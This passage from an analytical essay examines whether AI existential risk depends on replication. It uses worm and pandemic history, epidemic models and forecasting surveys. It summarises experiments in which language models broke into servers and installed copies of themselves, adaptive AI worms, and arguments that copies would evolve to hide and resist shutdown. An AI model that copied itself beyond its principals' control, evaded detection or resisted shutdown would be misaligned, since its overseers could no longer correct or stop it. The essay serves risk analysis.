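A company that runs a million instances generally knows where they are and can stop paying for them. Nobody has that kind of control over a spreading pathogen. Copying by people can therefore provide supply and reach, but it makes the harm persist only while someone keeps the copies running. In a permanent dictatorship, the rulers would keep them running. In gradual disempowerment, competition and dependence would make people reluctant to shut them down.

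The difference also affects which precautions would help. Testing whether a model can copy itself to another machine wouldn't prevent a government from ordering 8 million instances. Limits on computing power or rules about who can command AI soldiers might. A dictator might welcome strict tests for self-replication, because an instance he hadn't ordered might not obey him.

The two kinds of copying can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a company gives an AI manager a budget and lets it start new instances of itself whenever there is more work. People have approved the budget but not each copy, so on a strict definition the system is replicating itself. Karnofsky's growing population of copies could also become self-replicating in this sense if the copies began renting computers for themselves.

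Companies that hand over more and more decisions to AI may well let it decide when to start new instances of itself, so gradual disempowerment could come to include self-replication. But it wouldn't depend on self-replication, because even if the law required a person to approve every new instance, competition would give that person a strong reason to keep approving them.

### When everything counts as replication

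Another way to rescue the thesis is to widen the meaning of "replication". In a nuclear warhead, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split others, and about 80 doublings would be enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. This is a branching process with a reproduction number above 1. But if it counts as replication, the atomic bomb is a replicator, and the thesis would lose the contrast between pathogens and bombs that it started from.

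Many other things multiply in some sense. Fire spreads from a burning house to its neighbours. One country's missiles prompt its rival to build more, and when a company cuts its costs with AI, others soon do the same. Lock-in may rely on several stored copies of a ruler's values. People must have children for any dictatorship to last beyond one generation, even one with no computers.

Ideas also multiply. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as variants that compete to replicate and persist, and they give an example from AI. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. The personality spread without any model copying itself,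 and it did little harm.

If all these processes count, nothing could refute the thesis. An asteroid impact might qualify because the hot debris would start fires that spread. But ordinary disasters would qualify too. If every existential catastrophe and 95% of smaller disasters involve multiplication in this loose sense, learning that a disaster involves it would raise the odds that the disaster is existential by only about 5%.

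A more useful rule is to count a process as replication only if new copies can carry the harm to new places or restart it after people have removed it. Fission doesn't qualify, because the chain reaction ends when the warhead blows itself apart. Stored backups are a closer call, because they help a regime persist by restoring its values after damage. But they don't quite qualify either, since their number stays fixed and they can't carry the regime anywhere or enforce its orders.

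Fire is the hardest case, because the argument for nuclear winter depends on fires growing well beyond what the explosions ignite. Someone who thinks catastrophe depends on copying could reasonably say that such fires replicate. But they spread only as far as there is fuel, and a fire in one country doesn't start another on a different continent. The famine would become global because of the soot, which doesn't multiply. Even if the fires count as replication, they explain the destruction of cities better than the danger to everyone else.

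### What is left of the thesis

On a narrow version of the thesis, AI can cause an existential catastrophe only through self-replication or payload replication. All four routes threaten this claim, but entrenched power and gradual disempowerment threaten it most directly, because neither needs an AI that copies itself or a weapon that multiplies. A defender of the claim would have to either find some other fault with these two routes, for example by arguing that rivals would always bring down a dictator eventually, or limit the claim to extinction, which neither route is likely to cause.

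The broad version counts every process that multiplies, so it avoids these counterexamples, but it is nearly uninformative. Almost all AI systems are involved in something that multiplies, so a regulator couldn't use this version to decide which ones to worry about.

An intermediate claim is that an existential catastrophe from AI requires either replication or mass copying by people. This seems true of gradual disempowerment, and probably of permanent dictatorship unless one instance could do the work of millions. It is false of nuclear war, if a nuclear war could be existential, and uncertain for an AI in control of infrastructure. Where the claim holds, the copies matter mainly as cheap and obedient labour, which is a different danger from contagion.

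On this middle version, a strict limit on the number of instances would block some of the routes. But unless people also controlled the computers left spare, the limit would leave more room for an AI that copied itself. Karnofsky considers a world in which people deliberately run human-level AI on only a tiny share of the available computers. He quotes Carl Shulman, who describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An AI that hacked into a few servers could then make copies of itself, earn money and recruit people to run many more.

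## Is replication enough by itself?

An AI that copied itself onto hacked servers would have supply, reach and persistence, the three advantages of replication. Computer worms and common viruses have long had the same advantages, and none has come close to ending humanity or its prospects. The reasons for this show what a replicator needs besides copying itself.

### Worms and viruses that ended nothing

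In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first worms on the internet. By a rough estimate it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then connected. The worm destroyed no files, but it sometimes reinfected machines, and the extra copies slowed them until they were unusable. The slowdown made the worm obvious, and within days programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it.

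The Conficker worm appeared in 2008, a month after Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw it exploited, and infected millions of computers whose owners had not installed the fix. The copies checked a changing list of internet addresses for instructions, so a group of companies and researchers worked out the list and blocked the addresses in advance. Infected machines kept turning up for more than a decade. But the worm's creators used it for little beyond sending spam and selling fake antivirus software, so most of the copies did almost nothing.

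The worms of 2017 did much more damage. WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted British hospitals. Its cost is often put at about $4 billion. It slowed abruptly when a researcher registered a web address he had found in its code, because each new copy checked that address and shut down if it got an answer. A month later, NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage, about as much as the world economy produced in an hour. It spread mainly inside the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine, which limited its reach. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that every worm so far has carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching a few flaws has been enough to interrupt it.

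Some viruses have spread far more successfully than any worm. The Epstein–Barr virus infects more than nine in ten adults and stays in the body for life. It can cause glandular fever and contributes to some cancers, but most carriers never notice it. Smallpox was much deadlier, killing about 30% of the people who caught it and perhaps 300 million in the 20th century alone. However, survivors became immune, a vaccine protected everyone else, and the virus had no animal host in which to survive. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

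### Spread and deadliness

How far a disease spreads and how many of its victims it kills are separate questions. In the standard epidemic model, everyone mixes evenly and nobody catches the disease twice. Let m be the reproduction number at the start, when nobody is immune. The share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, then satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−mz)

The same equation gives the chance of an outbreak taking off in a branching process. If f is the fatality rate among those infected, the share of the population that dies is f × z.

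| Reproduction number m | Share infected | Share of population killed if f = 1% | Fatality rate needed to kill 10% of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 1.0% | 10% |

A disease with m = 3 and a 1% fatality rate would kill about 75 million people worldwide. That is less than a tenth of the deaths needed to meet forecasters' threshold for a global catastrophe, which is 10% of the world's population. Doubling the fatality rate would double the deaths, but doubling m to 6 would add far fewer, because nearly everyone already catches the disease when m is 3.

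Contagiousness matters more for extinction. With m = 3, even a disease that killed everyone who caught it would miss 6% of humanity, or nearly half a billion people. In the model, a disease with m = 15, about as contagious as measles, would miss only a few thousand people. But real people don't mix evenly, and they avoid one another when they are afraid, so many more would escape. For the same reason, RAND's researchers doubted that a pandemic would reach every isolated community.

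### Do deadly diseases spread less?

Patients who die quickly have less time to infect others. Suppose a patient infects b people a day, and that patients recover at a daily rate g and die at a daily rate d. The average illness then lasts 1/(g + d) days, so

m = b/(g + d)

If b stays the same, a higher death rate lowers m, so milder strains outcompete deadlier ones. But a strain that multiplies faster in the body may make patients both sicker and more contagious. If b rises with the square root of d, for example, m is highest when d equals g, and half the patients die. Natural selection therefore doesn't always make diseases mild.

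In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control the country's rabbits, and the original strain killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had largely replaced it, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. The new strains still killed most infected rabbits, but the rabbits also evolved resistance, and Australia still has many of them.

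The trade-off is weaker if death comes long after transmission. Without treatment, HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but it spread worldwide because people live with it for years first.

Engineered pathogens might also escape the trade-off because they would need to spread for only one pandemic, while natural strains survive only if they keep spreading. Milder variants might eventually replace an engineered pathogen, as they did among the rabbits, but a pandemic can cross the world in months. Nobody knows, though, whether a single pathogen can be extremely contagious, kill nearly everyone it infects and resist every treatment. The trade-off is a reason to expect natural pandemics to stay well short of extinction, but it offers only weak protection against deliberate ones.

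### The dispute over AI that copies itself

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, argued in 2024 that AI able to replicate and fully adapt outside human control would be a point of no return. By full adaptation he meant that it could change itself to avoid detection and resist shutdown. If a suitable chip cost $1 an hour to rent, an AI that reliably earned more than that could pay for a second copy, and the two could pay for more. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off, but he thought that removing all of them would be too difficult and disruptive. Someone could download the model again, or a copy could lie dormant on a private computer. Switching off the internet would disrupt food deliveries to cities.

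He then argued from natural selection. Copies that hid well or resisted shutdown would outlast the others, so the population would become better at both. Selection would also favour goals that helped the copies survive, and the copies would eventually compete with people for energy and space. Segerie gave a 60% chance that fully adaptive replication would start an irreversible, gradual loss of control. He didn't expect the earliest systems to kill everyone, and he thought people might be able to stop clumsy ones.

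The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that he did not find this threat very compelling. Such systems would operate at the margins of society while people constantly tried to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with far less computing power. If they started spending serious money, they would have to fool the police too. Ngo accepted that a superintelligent system could do all this. For AI closer to human ability, he worried more about the millions of models that people would deploy on purpose, including in sensitive work such as AI research. He also considered the argument from natural selection fairly weak.

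They disagree mainly about whether survival is enough. If Segerie is right, a population of AIs that nobody can remove has unlimited time to become dangerous, whereas if Ngo is right, it falls further behind everyone else's AI while it hides.

### What AI systems can do now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines. Its *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025, measures each ability separately. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeded in 7% of its attempts would meet it. Models were good at renting servers but failed identity checks and struggled to set up copies that would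 last. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded that the models posed no credible threat yet but were improving rapidly.

A year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested the whole process. Researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download, running on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a working copy of itself. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy reached India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. Claude Opus 4.6, which had to copy another model's weights because it had no access to its own, succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. An Opus model released nine months earlier had managed 6%.

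The targets were easy, however, each with one simple flaw and no further defences. The AI had to find the flaw itself, but the researchers told it which machine to attack. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the AI executive Jeff Watkins was more worried about criminals using AI to speed up ordinary attacks than about AI roaming the internet by itself.

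A rough calculation shows how much the supply of weak targets matters. In the third stage of one series of tests, about 6% of the runs without a refusal produced a working copy. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. If each attempt took an hour and companies took a typical ten days to notice an intruder, a copy would have time for 240 attempts. Its reproduction number would then be about 14, but only if it could find 240 equally weak machines with suitable chips. The researchers think finding such machines is the likely bottleneck outside the laboratory.

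Guan and colleagues built a worm without one of the weaknesses of older worms. Its AI works out a separate attack for each machine, so patching one flaw doesn't stop it. Over a week, it spread to an average of 20 of the 33 machines on an isolated network that the researchers had filled with common flaws. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after the AI's training ended.

The newest experiments use cheap household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports work at Anthropic in which 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, together ran one AI model that wrote about 18 words a minute. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 spread AI software to all eight simulated devices on a network in four out of five trials.

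But GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that the model was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. The devices also accepted commands without a login. In The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), software executive Gregory Kurtzer objects that the experiments showed neither self-replication nor hacking. His objection is fair, but other teams had already demonstrated both. It is still unproven that a model small enough for such devices could do everything itself. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

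### How the dispute looks now

Segerie's prediction that AI would soon be able to replicate has largely come true, at least against weak targets. Models can also adapt to a limited extent. In the Anthropic experiments, passing notes from one generation of copies to the next raised a small model's success rate at installing AI on new devices from 45% to as much as 84%, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report.

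There is less evidence for his argument about natural selection. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small models can in principle replicate and evolve, and that selection improves them. But a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its own mutation rate to zero, which may limit its evolution. Selection cannot act on perfect copies unless they learn different things or alter themselves. Hintze also found that large models could not yet feasibly reproduce by training their own offspring.

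Ngo's argument about computing power has held up well. Criminals have already hijacked more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes, in a network called Kimwolf. The network could run about 133,000 copies of an AI model if each copy used 15 devices. But 华尔街见闻 reports that the devices' combined computing power would equal that of about 40 of the specialized chips that AI companies use. The largest data centres have more than 100,000 such chips, and matching 100,000 would take 5 billion TV boxes. A replicator that broke into data centres could obtain much more power, but The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments didn't demonstrate this.

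It is less clear whether people could remove such a population. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), when internet providers quarantined customers whose devices belonged to Mirai, an older network of hijacked devices, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody told the customers. At a steady rate of removal, the number of infections would halve every 3.8 days with quarantine and every 7.2 days without it. A replicator would have to double faster than that to keep growing. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, so the population could either grow or shrink. Even if defenders cleaned 92% of a network as large as Kimwolf, 160,000 infected devices would remain.

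Recent incidents support Ngo's view that AI inside institutions is the larger worry. OpenAI had launched the 1,200 agents that joined forces in July 2026, and they used its computing power. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat self-replication as a capability that automatically triggers stronger safeguards. That fits Ngo's ranking of the dangers but is weak evidence for it, because companies have a commercial interest in removing limits that their models are close to reaching.

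A population of AI copies that nobody can completely remove now looks realistic. It is much harder to see how such a population would overtake the AI in data centres, unless it was already far more capable than the people and systems trying to remove it. Without that advantage, it might resemble the Conficker worm, which lasted for years without threatening civilization.

### What else a replicator needs

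For replication to lead to an existential catastrophe, at least five other conditions have to hold.

| Condition | What it requires | A replicator that didn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per copy | The copies or cases do enough damage, individually or together | Epstein–Barr virus: most carriers never notice it |
| Resources for growth | New hosts, money or computing power remain available | NotPetya: it spread little beyond connected company networks |
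| Failure of countermeasures | Immunity, patches and removal don't bring the reproduction number below 1 | Smallpox: vaccination eradicated it |
| No refuge | Nobody who could continue or rebuild stays out of reach | Myxoma virus: enough rabbits survived to repopulate Australia |
| No recovery | Survivors can't rebuild or regain control | The Black Death: population recovered, although Europe needed well over a century |

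If the catastrophe were permanent disempowerment, the harm would be a loss of influence rather than deaths, and a refuge would be any group still strong enough to resist.

Replication helps most with growth and with surviving countermeasures, because a large population can search more places and survive the loss of more copies. It doesn't make each copy harmful or guarantee that the harm reaches everyone. For example, when the NotPetya worm hit the shipping company Maersk, it wiped almost every machine that held the directory of the company's network. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it, and Maersk used it to rebuild the rest.

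Recovery can also fail for reasons unrelated to the replicator. After 1492, diseases from Europe, together with war and forced labour, killed most of the people of the Americas, perhaps 90% by some estimates. The epidemics made conquest much easier, but many of these societies never regained their independence because the conquerors kept the land they took.

Unlike a virus, a capable AI might plan to meet these conditions. It could choose the most damaging targets, search for survivors and sabotage attempts to rebuild, which would make it much more dangerous than a virus with the same reproduction number. But the extra danger would come from its abilities and goals, and a single system that had them might not need to replicate.

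## Do replicating threats become existential more often than others?

Smoking makes lung cancer far more likely, even though most smokers never get it. Replication might have a similar effect. It could be typical of the harms that become existential, even though it doesn't make a harm existential by itself.

Calling replication typical of existential catastrophes could mean that most of them would involve it, or that it makes a catastrophe more likely to become existential, and either claim can be true without the other.

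Imagine 1,000 global catastrophes, of which 100 involve replication.

| | Catastrophes | Become existential | Chance of becoming existential |
|---|---|---|---|
| With replication | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Without replication | 900 | 18 | 2% |

Replication makes a catastrophe ten times as likely to become existential. But only 20 of the 38 existential outcomes, or about 53%, involve replication, because catastrophes without it are much more common. A government that prepared only for replicating threats would be unprepared for the other 18.

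More generally, let w be the share of all catastrophes that involve replication, and let M be the factor by which replication multiplies the chance of an existential outcome. The share of existential outcomes that involve replication is then

wM / (wM + 1 − w)

If M stays at 10 but w falls from 10% to 1%, replication is present in only 9% of existential outcomes. If w is 90% and M is 1, replication is present in 90% of them, even though replicating threats become existential no more often than others.

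AI could change w without changing M. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. If replicating catastrophes also became five times as common in the imagined example, there would be 500 of them, and 100 would become existential. Replication's share of the existential outcomes would rise from 53% to 85%, even though each replicating catastrophe would be no more likely to become existential than before.

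The two measures also differ in real forecasts. In late 2025, forecasters answering the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) on Metaculus, a public prediction site, gave a 2% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to nanotechnology, but a 48% chance that a nanotechnology catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity. For AI, the two figures were 28% and 30%. Multiplying each pair gives about a 1% chance that a global catastrophe would be due to nanotechnology and kill that many people, and about an 8% chance for AI. By these forecasts, AI is much more likely to nearly end humanity, even though a nanotechnology catastrophe would be deadlier if it happened.

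### The 2022 tournament

The best-known attempt to compare such threats is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 were experts in relevant fields. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

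For each threat, the forecasters estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They also estimated the chance of extinction, which the institute defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Dividing the second forecast by the first gives a rough estimate of how likely a catastrophe would be to end in extinction. The table uses the median forecasts for AI from Hadshar, for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute, and for pathogens from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

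| Threat | Superforecasters: extinction / catastrophe | Ratio | Experts: extinction / catastrophe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% / 2.13% | 18% | 3% / 12% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% / 4% | 1.9% | 0.55% / 8% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% / 0.8% | 1.3% | 1% / 3% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% / 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% / 0.85% | 1.2% |

The superforecasters' figures imply that a nuclear catastrophe is slightly more likely to end in extinction than an engineered pandemic, although nuclear weapons don't replicate. The experts' figures imply that an engineered pandemic is almost five times as likely to end in extinction as a nuclear catastrophe.

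Both groups put natural pandemics last. The ratio for engineered pathogens is about 7 times as high as for natural ones among superforecasters and 28 times as high among experts. Both kinds of pathogen replicate, so replication can't explain this gap. A more likely explanation is that engineered pathogens might escape the trade-off between spread and deadliness.

The superforecasters and experts disagree most about the last step, from a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity to extinction. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity. On their figures, about one in five of those pandemics would go on to kill 10%, but only one in 80 of those that killed 10% would cause extinction. On the experts' figures, the same two chances are 29% and 33%. The superforecasters' doubts about the last step resemble RAND's.

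AI has the highest ratio among superforecasters and the second highest among experts, but it is unclear whether AI counts as a replicating threat. The forecasters discussed ways AI could cause extinction, including engineered diseases and tiny robots, which might replicate, and nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, which need not. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, suggests the ratio may also be high because AI could hunt down survivors, with or without copying itself.

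The share of extinction risk that involves replication depends largely on how we classify AI. Pathogens account for less than 3% of the sum of the superforecasters' median extinction forecasts for the four threats. If every AI extinction also involved replication, the share would be 84%. Adding medians is crude, and an epidemic released by AI might be counted twice, but even if we corrected for these problems, we still wouldn't know how AI would cause extinction.

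### What the forecasts leave out

Permanent dictatorship and gradual disempowerment, two of the strongest counterexamples to the replication thesis, could leave billions of people alive. Neither would count as a catastrophe or extinction in the tournament. The ratios therefore can't show whether replicating threats are more likely than others to become existential in the broad sense.

Permanent disempowerment is hard to turn into a forecasting question because someone has to be able to judge whether it has happened. Jhrosenberg, a researcher at the institute, wrote in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the team first wanted a definition close to Toby Ord's for a later study, but struggled to find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" and for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

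According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a 2023 survey asked AI researchers for a single probability that AI would cause either human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Because the question combined the two outcomes, we can't tell how much of either figure represents extinction.

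### How reliable are the ratios?

The experts' ratios compare different people as well as different threats. AI specialists judged AI, 13 nuclear specialists judged nuclear weapons, and only seven biorisk specialists answered the final survey on pathogens. People who worried more about one threat also tended to worry more about the others, so a few unusually worried biorisk specialists could explain the 33%. When Williams pools all the experts' answers, pathogens rank below both AI and nuclear weapons as a likely cause of extinction.

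The experts weren't typical of their fields either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays particular attention to existential risk. The superforecasters' figures are better for comparing threats because mostly the same people judged every threat.

But pathogens are a partial exception even there. The organisers feared that detailed discussion of deadly pathogens could give someone dangerous ideas, so they left catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens out of the main tournament. They asked about these risks in separate surveys before and after it, without requiring explanations. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' extinction forecast for engineered pathogens fell roughly tenfold, while their catastrophe forecast changed much less. Their earlier answers would therefore put the ratio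 for engineered pathogens well above the 1.9% for nuclear weapons.

Dividing one median by another can also mislead. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.01% and 1%. Their ratios of extinction to catastrophe are 50%, 0.5% and 10%, with a median of 10%. But dividing the median extinction forecast (0.5%) by the median catastrophe forecast (2%) gives 25%.

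People also find it hard to express very small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell about a millionfold, according to a comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who had more experience with probabilities or had already thought about the subject.

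Extinction forecasts are much smaller than catastrophe forecasts, so if people hesitate to write anything below 1%, they will exaggerate extinction more, and the ratio of extinction to catastrophe will be too high. Members of the public gave nuclear extinction a 1% chance by 2030, a thousand times the superforecasters' figure. Their ratio for 2100 was 20%, about ten times the superforecasters'.

The superforecasters' ratio for nuclear weapons rises from 0.2% for 2030 to 1.9% for 2100. They expected the number of warheads to grow only from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040, which hardly explains a ninefold increase. Replication can't explain it either, because nuclear weapons won't replicate at any point in the century, so a difference of this size between two threats is weak evidence that replication matters.

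The ratio also depends on which forecasters are counted. Nobody could check forecasts for 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so the institute paid participants partly for predicting what other participants would say. Among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this, the ratio for AI was about 5%, compared with 18% for all superforecasters. Among the equivalent fifth of AI experts, it was 8%, compared with 25% for all AI experts. But people who are good at predicting others' opinions may still be wrong about the next 75 years.

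Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests. Across all four tests, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%.

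The institute found no relationship between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risks, so we can't conclude that the experts are also right about extinction. Faster progress could raise everyone's forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who gave AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100 raised it to 1% when told to assume that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. The institute didn't publish a matching catastrophe forecast, so we can't tell whether the ratio would rise too.

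### What the 2026 panel adds

Newer forecasts take faster progress into account. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from the ninth wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In that wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as in the tournament, in two scenarios.

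| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of catastrophic risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. The institute calculated each respondent's share before taking the median, rather than dividing one median by another. Some forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

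The panel also considered smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. An infrastructure error need not replicate, although a cyberattack might use a worm. But an event must kill 800 million people to count as a global catastrophe, so the most common causes of smaller disasters may not be the most common causes of the worst ones.

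The panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. China and Russia already count as authoritarian on the index the panel used. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them if AI progressed rapidly. This forecast is relevant to entrenched power, which the 2022 tournament didn't cover. But authoritarian governments can fall, and the panel wasn't asked whether any of these would become permanent.

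The published results include no forecast of extinction, so they can't provide a new ratio for AI. Borrowing an extinction forecast from Metaculus doesn't solve the problem, because its forecasters were different people and weren't asked to assume either of LEAP's scenarios. Late in 2025, they gave a 2% chance that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5000 before 2100 (lbiii, 2024). Dividing that by LEAP's catastrophe forecasts would give a ratio of 20% in the rapid scenario and 100% in the slow one.

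Metaculus also asks directly whether a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, and its forecasters put the chance at 8% for a biological catastrophe and 5% for a nuclear one. The tournament's experts also put biological above nuclear, but with a much larger gap. Different people answered the two questions, and a disaster that killed 95% of humanity would still leave about 400 million survivors.

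Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cover concentrated power more directly in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts about the next five years. Assuming organisations and governments took no new precautions, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm and AI-driven centralization of power an 18% chance, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. The first category includes self-replication, but also deception, persuasion and weapons development. "Catastrophic" covered anything from $100 billion in losses to permanent authoritarian rule, so these results also can't be used to estimate how often a catastrophe would become existential.

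### What evidence would settle the question

There is no long record of global catastrophes that notes whether each involved replication and whether humanity recovered. Such a record would be the ideal evidence. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no precedents or even close analogies for estimating the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

Even a perfect record of past catastrophes would be of limited use. Some tournament forecasters used the "rule of three", by which an outcome that hasn't occurred in n independent cases probably has a probability below 3/n. After ten replicating catastrophes with no existential outcome, the chance of the next one becoming existential could still be as high as 30%. Showing that the chance was below 2% would take 150 such catastrophes, none of them existential. The method is also biased for extinction, because only survivors can keep records.

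Researchers could get somewhat better evidence by comparing how often replicating and non-replicating disasters grow from a million deaths to 10 million. But like the historical records of wars and epidemics, these comparisons wouldn't show whether the last communities would survive or whether people could rebuild.

Better forecasting questions would help in the meantime. Researchers could ask the same forecasters about pairs of catastrophes that differ only in replication. For example, a pair might involve two AI systems with the same abilities, except that only one can copy itself onto new machines. Forecasters would assume that each catastrophe had already begun, then estimate the chances of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Their answers would still be opinions, but a difference within a pair would reflect how much they thought replication added to those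 chances.

The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. They cover topics such as AI progress, climate technology and public health emergencies, so the answers will help show who forecasts accurately over eight years, but not how often catastrophes become existential.
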